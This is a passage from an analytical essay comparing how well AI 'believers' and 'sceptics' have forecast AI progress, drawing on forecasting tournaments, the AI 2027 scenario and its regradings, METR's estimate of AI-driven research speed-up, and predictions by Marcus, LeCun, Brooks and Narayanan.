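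But a computer can often check a formal proof in seconds, while testing a new training method properly may take weeks on thousands of chips. An idea that works on a small model can also fail on a large one. Faster thinking does not shorten these experiments, although better judgment about which ones to run would reduce the number needed. Waiting for experiments lowers λ in the formula, because extra research effort then produces less progress.

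METR's report supports Patel on the part of research that most resembles mathematics. Anthropic's models are improving quickly on well-specified tasks, and AI that is good at such tasks seems to be speeding up the company's work. The report does not settle whether models are getting better at choosing the questions. Kirgis and colleagues' agents could do the engineering for a research paper but could not satisfy the people who had asked the question. Higher scores on well-specified tasks would not show whether later agents could do so.

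## Who has forecast AI progress better, the believers or the sceptics?

Forecasters who expected rapid progress have usually predicted AI's test scores more accurately than those who expected slow progress, though both groups' predictions were often too low. Sceptics have better predicted how long AI takes to become reliable and to change ordinary life. They have also been more accurate about when superintelligence would arrive, mainly because it has not arrived. Here, "believers" are people who expect superintelligence within about a decade, and "sceptics" are people who doubt it will come that soon.

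### A tournament held just before ChatGPT

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists to forecast dangers to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They forecast alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and specialists, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants were rewarded for accurate forecasts and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. They last updated their forecasts on October 31, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

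By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI results that then happened:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
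| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If we treat these as yes-or-no forecasts, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58, both far worse than the 0.25 baseline. The four results are not independent, though, because language models improved faster than expected, which affected all four.

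The olympiad result also surprised prominent believers. In an exchange that began in 2021, Yudkowsky gave AI at least a 16% chance of a gold medal by 2025, and Paul Christiano, a researcher who expected a more gradual takeoff, gave it about 8%. Yudkowsky's estimate was seven times the superforecasters', but he still thought a gold medal was unlikely.

The experts' lead on AI may be partly due to optimism about their own field. The experts were also more optimistic than the superforecasters about climate technology, which made them less accurate. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the real cost was $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

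### Forecasts one year ahead

Believers had a better test at the end of 2024, when the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI's progress in 2025. Half of the 421 who answered expected machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
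|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = expert level) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55%, or 72% with o3 | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, or 24% with o3 | 40% | 41% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
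| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted test scores impressively well, especially on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. They did worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory. Revenue was nearly twice what they expected, and public concern less than a third. Their median forecasts gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for its models' hacking ability, 65% for their autonomy and 30% for their usefulness in making weapons such as pathogens. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so the median forecasts had a Brier score of about 0.26, roughly what a 50% forecast for each would have scored.

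Cotra, who came third of the 421, made the same kind of mistakes. In a post republished from Planned Obsolescence, she found that she had somewhat overestimated test scores and greatly underestimated revenue. She noted that this is the opposite of the usual warning that people underestimate scores and overestimate AI's usefulness.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which expects AGI much later, underestimated progress on a coding test. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, and concludes that the experts were substantially underestimating progress. A reader pointed out that the set had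 only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five and the experts' 2026 forecast amounted to about two. A miss of three answers is small on its own, but it fits the pattern from 2022.

The panel also underestimated near-term progress in mathematics. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. There are seven of these problems, each with a $1 million prize. Spread evenly, that chance is about 6% a year. According to Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, within about a year AI had apparently solved one of the problems and a mathematician working with Claude had proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. The experts' forecast has a respectable Brier score of 0.16, but a planner who relied on it would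 have been unprepared for solutions so soon.

### What AI 2027 predicted

*AI 2027*, a scenario that five authors published in April 2025, is the believers' most detailed forecast. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI, and another, Eli Lifland, had an excellent record in forecasting contests. The scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents are unreliable in 2025 but make its software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. In 2027 the agents take over all its programming and then the rest of its research, and the company has superintelligence by the end of the year.

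Lifland said on AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the authors wanted *AI 2027* to be as plausible as a story with that much detail could be, though they knew a vaguer one would be more likely to come true. The story's date was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

Many readers took *AI 2027* seriously because of a forecast Kokotajlo had written in 2021, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises that forecast highly and lists some errors. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. He expected AI to first beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but that also happened in 2022. He also expected a wave of AI propaganda that did not appear. The blog's writer co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge, and many people wrote scenarios in 2021 that nobody remembers.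 Still, Kokotajlo published his before ChatGPT existed, and his error about Diplomacy was to expect progress too late.

### Sixty-five per cent of what?

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's assessment of its own scenario, compared how fast each quantity had moved with how fast it moved in *AI 2027*, and concluded that reality was moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. That figure measures speed, not the share of predictions that came true. For example, the scenario had the leading company's value rising from $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion in June. OpenAI reached $500 billion in October, after about six months instead of two, which is a third of the predicted pace. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. Revenue ran slightly ahead of the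 forecast, at about $20 billion for OpenAI against a predicted $18 billion.

The overall figure depends on how you average. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the authors averaged by category, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The scenario's takeoff begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 58% of the scenario's pace, it would begin after 36 months, in April 2028, and at 84% after 25 months, in May 2027.

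The authors regraded the scenario in August 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, and Kokotajlo used 75%. Part of the rise may come from dropping the predictions for mid-2025 test scores, which included the bad miss on SWE-bench. The authors acknowledged other failures, including the prediction that China would merge its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026. Their worst numerical error was about how many people would see AI as an important issue, the same mistake that the 421 forecasters made.

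Grading a scenario by its pace assumes that the world is following the scenario's route, so a wrong prediction is usually graded as late rather than wrong. Forecasters may also revise their estimate of the starting point. The authors' score for how much AI speeds up research was very low, and one of them explained in a reply on Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had revised their estimate of the level of speed-up, not of how fast it was growing.

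Naam compared the scenario with work inside AI companies and found a much larger gap. The original forecast implied that by now AI would complete software tasks that take people months. He estimates that such tasks are more than 100 times as long as the real tasks that models finish reliably at OpenAI, and that the gap widened between June and October 2026. The authors had warned that test tasks might be much easier than real work, but they had not expected such a large difference. Revenue, however, has grown faster than the scenario forecast. It had the leading company earning at a rate of $55 billion a year by the end of 2026, and Anthropic had passed $65 billion by July.

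### A moving date and its headlines

Kokotajlo and Lifland have published their forecasts for years, so anyone can see how they changed. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the years by which each man thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving, with AGI defined strictly as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental work:

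| When he made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* appeared | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Neither of them therefore had a median of 2027 when they published a scenario with that year in its title. Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely single year, which can be earlier than the median. For example, if a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 5% in 2030, and spreads the rest over later years, the most likely year is 2027 but the median is the end of 2030.

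Newspapers missed this distinction when the two men pushed back their dates. The Guardian's headline in January 2026 was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and the Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror ran similar stories. According to the AI Futures Project, these articles compared the old most likely year with a new median, which made the delay look longer than it was. They also attributed to Kokotajlo the output of a model that used Lifland's assumptions. The project admits that it had not displayed the comparable figures prominently, and having a date in the forecast's title also makes the mistake more likely.

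Three months later, the dates started to move earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers.

METR's November report on Anthropic moved them much further. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher", better than a company's whole human research staff, would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this an even chance of happening before 2029. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, presented the update as a former OpenAI researcher changing his position, and quoted him as saying he felt fear, sadness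 and anger.

### Five months ahead, on one measure

Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if METR is right, AI now makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, which puts the world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The scenario reaches 1.9 at the end of 2026, but that figure is for software research alone, while METR's is for all progress, including the part that comes from bigger computers. If software research and bigger computers each used to supply half of progress, as in Cotra's calculation, making software research 1.9 times as fast speeds up overall progress by a factor of only 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.9 = 1.45. An overall factor of 1.7 requires software research to go 2.4 times as fast.

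The believers' own model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up this large by November, even with Kokotajlo's aggressive assumptions. If METR's estimate is correct, that forecast has a Brier score above 0.92, so the best-known believers underestimated progress about as badly as the superforecasters did on the olympiad.

The five months apply only to this measure, which in August the authors had rated as far behind the scenario. The national AI project that the scenario predicted for China has still not appeared. The authors support the new date with several extrapolations, most of which give dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. But these rely heavily on data from Anthropic, including its employees' estimates of their own productivity, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Kokotajlo's dates have also reversed direction twice in two years. Such large reversals suggest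 that he may be giving the latest news too much weight, although a careful forecaster can also move back and forth as evidence arrives.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, also expected less. According to thezvi, he had forecast that AI would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's central estimate is well above that, but METR said it would not be surprised by a total acceleration of only 1.3. If AI accounted for 80% of that acceleration, AI alone would have sped up progress by a factor of 1.24, which is within Greenblatt's range. 凤凰网 reports that METR's figure for the growth of Anthropic's scores varied from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed its assumptions about the difficulty of the tests. Greenblatt's forecast was probably too low, but the redactions make it hard to be more certain.

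Greenblatt has doubted the boldest dates, though he is not sceptical about AI in general. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he gave Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 about a 6% chance of coming true. With a few months left, that looks like a good forecast. A forecaster can therefore underestimate how much AI speeds up research and still be right to doubt a company's date.

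### Marcus and LeCun

Sceptics have made fewer forecasts that anyone can grade. Gary Marcus's best-known claim is the title of a March 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. It had no deadline and didn't define a wall, so it can't be scored. But if it meant that deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, would soon stop producing large improvements, it was wrong. Over the next four years, deep-learning models went from struggling with school mathematics to winning olympiad gold.

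His dated predictions have done better. At the start of 2025 he published 25 predictions for the year. He said there would be no AGI, which was correct on most definitions. He said companies would hype AI agents endlessly but the agents would be far from reliable outside narrow uses. That was mostly correct, although coding turned out to be a large and lucrative "narrow use". He also said profits from AI models would stay modest or nonexistent. They did, but a reader could easily have taken this to mean that customers would not pay much, and revenue grew almost fivefold. Finally, he wrote that there might well be no model that people would see as a leap on the scale of GPT-4. The disappointment over GPT-5 supports this prediction, though "might well" hedged it enough that such a leap would not have proved it wrong.

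Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage is a stronger test because Brundage gave him generous odds. Marcus pays $2,000 to charity if AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, and Brundage pays $20,000 if it can't. Brundage should accept those terms only if he thinks he has at least a 91% chance of winning (20,000/22,000). In July 2026, Marcus counted no more than two tasks that AI could do, so Brundage's confidence looks excessive, though models are improving quickly at the kind of work some of the tasks involve.

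In January 2022, Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object sitting on it, because no text explains this. Within about a year, models were answering such questions correctly. LeCun could reply that a correct answer doesn't prove that the model understands tables, but he had given the example as something it would not learn.

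LeCun also had a mathematical argument. If a model has a chance e of going wrong with each word it produces, and can't recover, the chance that an answer of n words is still right is

(1 − e)ⁿ.

If a model has a 0.1% chance of error at each word, a 1,000-word answer is right 37% of the time, and a 10,000-word answer about once in 22,000 attempts. LeCun concluded from this compounding of errors that models of this type were doomed. He was wrong to treat the error rate as if it could not fall far, and he left out that models can notice and correct their errors. Each time the error rate halves, a model can handle an answer twice as long with the same chance of success. LeCun's formula has the same form as Toby Ord's rule for how success falls as tasks get longer, which fits the data fairly well.

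One of his forecasts is open until January 2030. He said at Davos in January 2025 that within five years nobody in their right mind would use today's kind of language model as the central part of an AI system. So far, companies are using such models more and more.

### Brooks and the driverless taxi

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once ran MIT's AI laboratory, has done more than any other sceptic to make his views easy to score. On January 1, 2018, he published dated predictions, running to 2050, about self-driving cars, AI and space travel. He has scored them every New Year since, beginning with *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019). Many take the form "no earlier than" a given year.

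Brooks was right in his main claim about self-driving cars, that they would take much longer than their makers promised. In April 2019 Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but it had none. Brooks had said in 2018 that even a limited driverless taxi service in a major American city, with fixed stops, would not come before 2022.

But Brooks seems to have been too pessimistic about what came next. He did not expect a driverless taxi service that lets passengers choose where to get in and out, even within a restricted area, before 2032. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened its driverless cars to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020 and to everyone in San Francisco in 2024. Brooks has objected to calling such services driverless when people at a distance help the cars out of trouble. His objection is fair as a point about how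 much the technology can do alone, but a passenger riding with nobody in the driver's seat would probably judge his prediction wrong. His forecast that such taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 largest American cities before 2028 is much less likely to be wrong.

His predictions about AI raise the same problem as Kurzweil's. He expected a "next big thing" beyond deep learning to emerge between 2023 and 2027, and later gave himself credit for large language models. But these models are built with deep learning, so a strict grader would say the thing he predicted has not appeared.

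"No earlier than" forecasts also favour the sceptic until the event happens. Someone who says "not this year" every year for 20 years, when the event happens in the twentieth, is right 95% of the time but wrong in the one year that mattered. Brooks deserves more credit than such a forecaster because he chose particular years and could have been proved wrong much sooner.

### A forecast about adoption

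People often group Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University with the sceptics, although their forecast in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) is mostly about how fast AI will spread rather than what it will be able to do. They expect AI to be as important as the Industrial Revolution and to spread about as gradually as earlier technologies. In a July 2026 talk at a machine-learning conference, published as *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) divided the process into four stages: better models, products built on them, early adoption, and the reorganisation of work. He said the last stage takes decades and has not really begun even in software, where adoption is furthest along.

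A believer could therefore be right about every test score in 2026 without contradicting him. The slow adoption and flat profits of 2026 mostly fit his forecast. AI companies' revenue fits less well, since it grew faster than even the believers expected. But revenue measures sales, and a company can buy a lot of AI before it reorganises anything.

Narayanan also said that the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as recursive self-improvement. He deserves credit for naming this exception before METR published its finding. But he did not say how large a speed-up would count, so we can't tell whether a doubling at one company is the start of a discontinuity or just a fast year. His other claim, that no milestone in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work, is easier to test. It would be false if mass unemployment followed soon after a company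 automated its own research.

### Right about direction

The philosopher Dan Williams calls himself a "responsible" sceptic, meaning one who accepts that AI is improving fast. In November 2026 he divided the believers' view into three claims: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly lead to superintelligence, and superintelligence will rapidly transform the world. He argued that the good sceptical arguments challenge only the speed and scale of these developments, not their direction. They suggest that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence patchier and change more gradual. Because he finds none of these arguments conclusive, he thinks governments should allow for the possibility that the believers are right.

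He is persuasive about the sceptics who denied that AI would keep improving. Anyone who expected deep learning to stall in 2022 now has a lot to explain. But it is easier to forecast that AI will get much better than that superintelligence will arrive in 2027, and believers shouldn't get credit for the second forecast just because they were right about the first. Simon and Minsky were also right in the 1960s that machines would become much more capable. Machines later beat the world chess champion and wrote essays, but someone who planned on Simon and Minsky's dates would have been wrong by decades.

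Williams also uses the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for olympiad gold as evidence that believers forecast better than their critics. But the superforecasters were generalists, and few had argued publicly against AI. It would be fairer to compare believers with sceptics who answered the same questions. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI after 2030 scored only slightly better than people who expected it by 2030, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

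### Why a good record does not carry over

That result makes sense if people disagree less about test scores than about what the scores mean. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. Erdil could hold that view and still expect rapid progress on tests if he considers a high score weaker evidence of AGI than Lifland does. If both had forecast 40% on FrontierMath and the result was 41%, both forecasts would be accurate, but we still wouldn't know which of them is right about AGI.

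The 2022 tournament was partly meant to test whether short-term accuracy could identify the people to trust about the long term. The first 38 answers gave no sign that it could. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations near zero between participants' accuracy and their views on the risks to humanity by 2100, and the most accurate quarter did not consistently side with either the worried or the unworried.

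The best way to forecast also depends on the question. Extrapolating the trend helps when predicting next year's test scores. Predicting when driverless taxis will reach most cities requires considering regulators, accidents and rare situations on the road, as well as how quickly the software improves. Companies' revenue depends on customers, whom both sides have misjudged.

Forecasting when superintelligence will arrive requires all of this, and also a judgement about whether the trend itself will change. Extending the trend has produced better forecasts than most people's over a year or two, but it can't show whether progress will rise above the trend as AI contributes to its own development, or fall below it as computing power and easy discoveries run short. Believers and sceptics disagree mainly about whether and how the trend will change, and until 2026 hardly any of the questions they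 had answered could test this.
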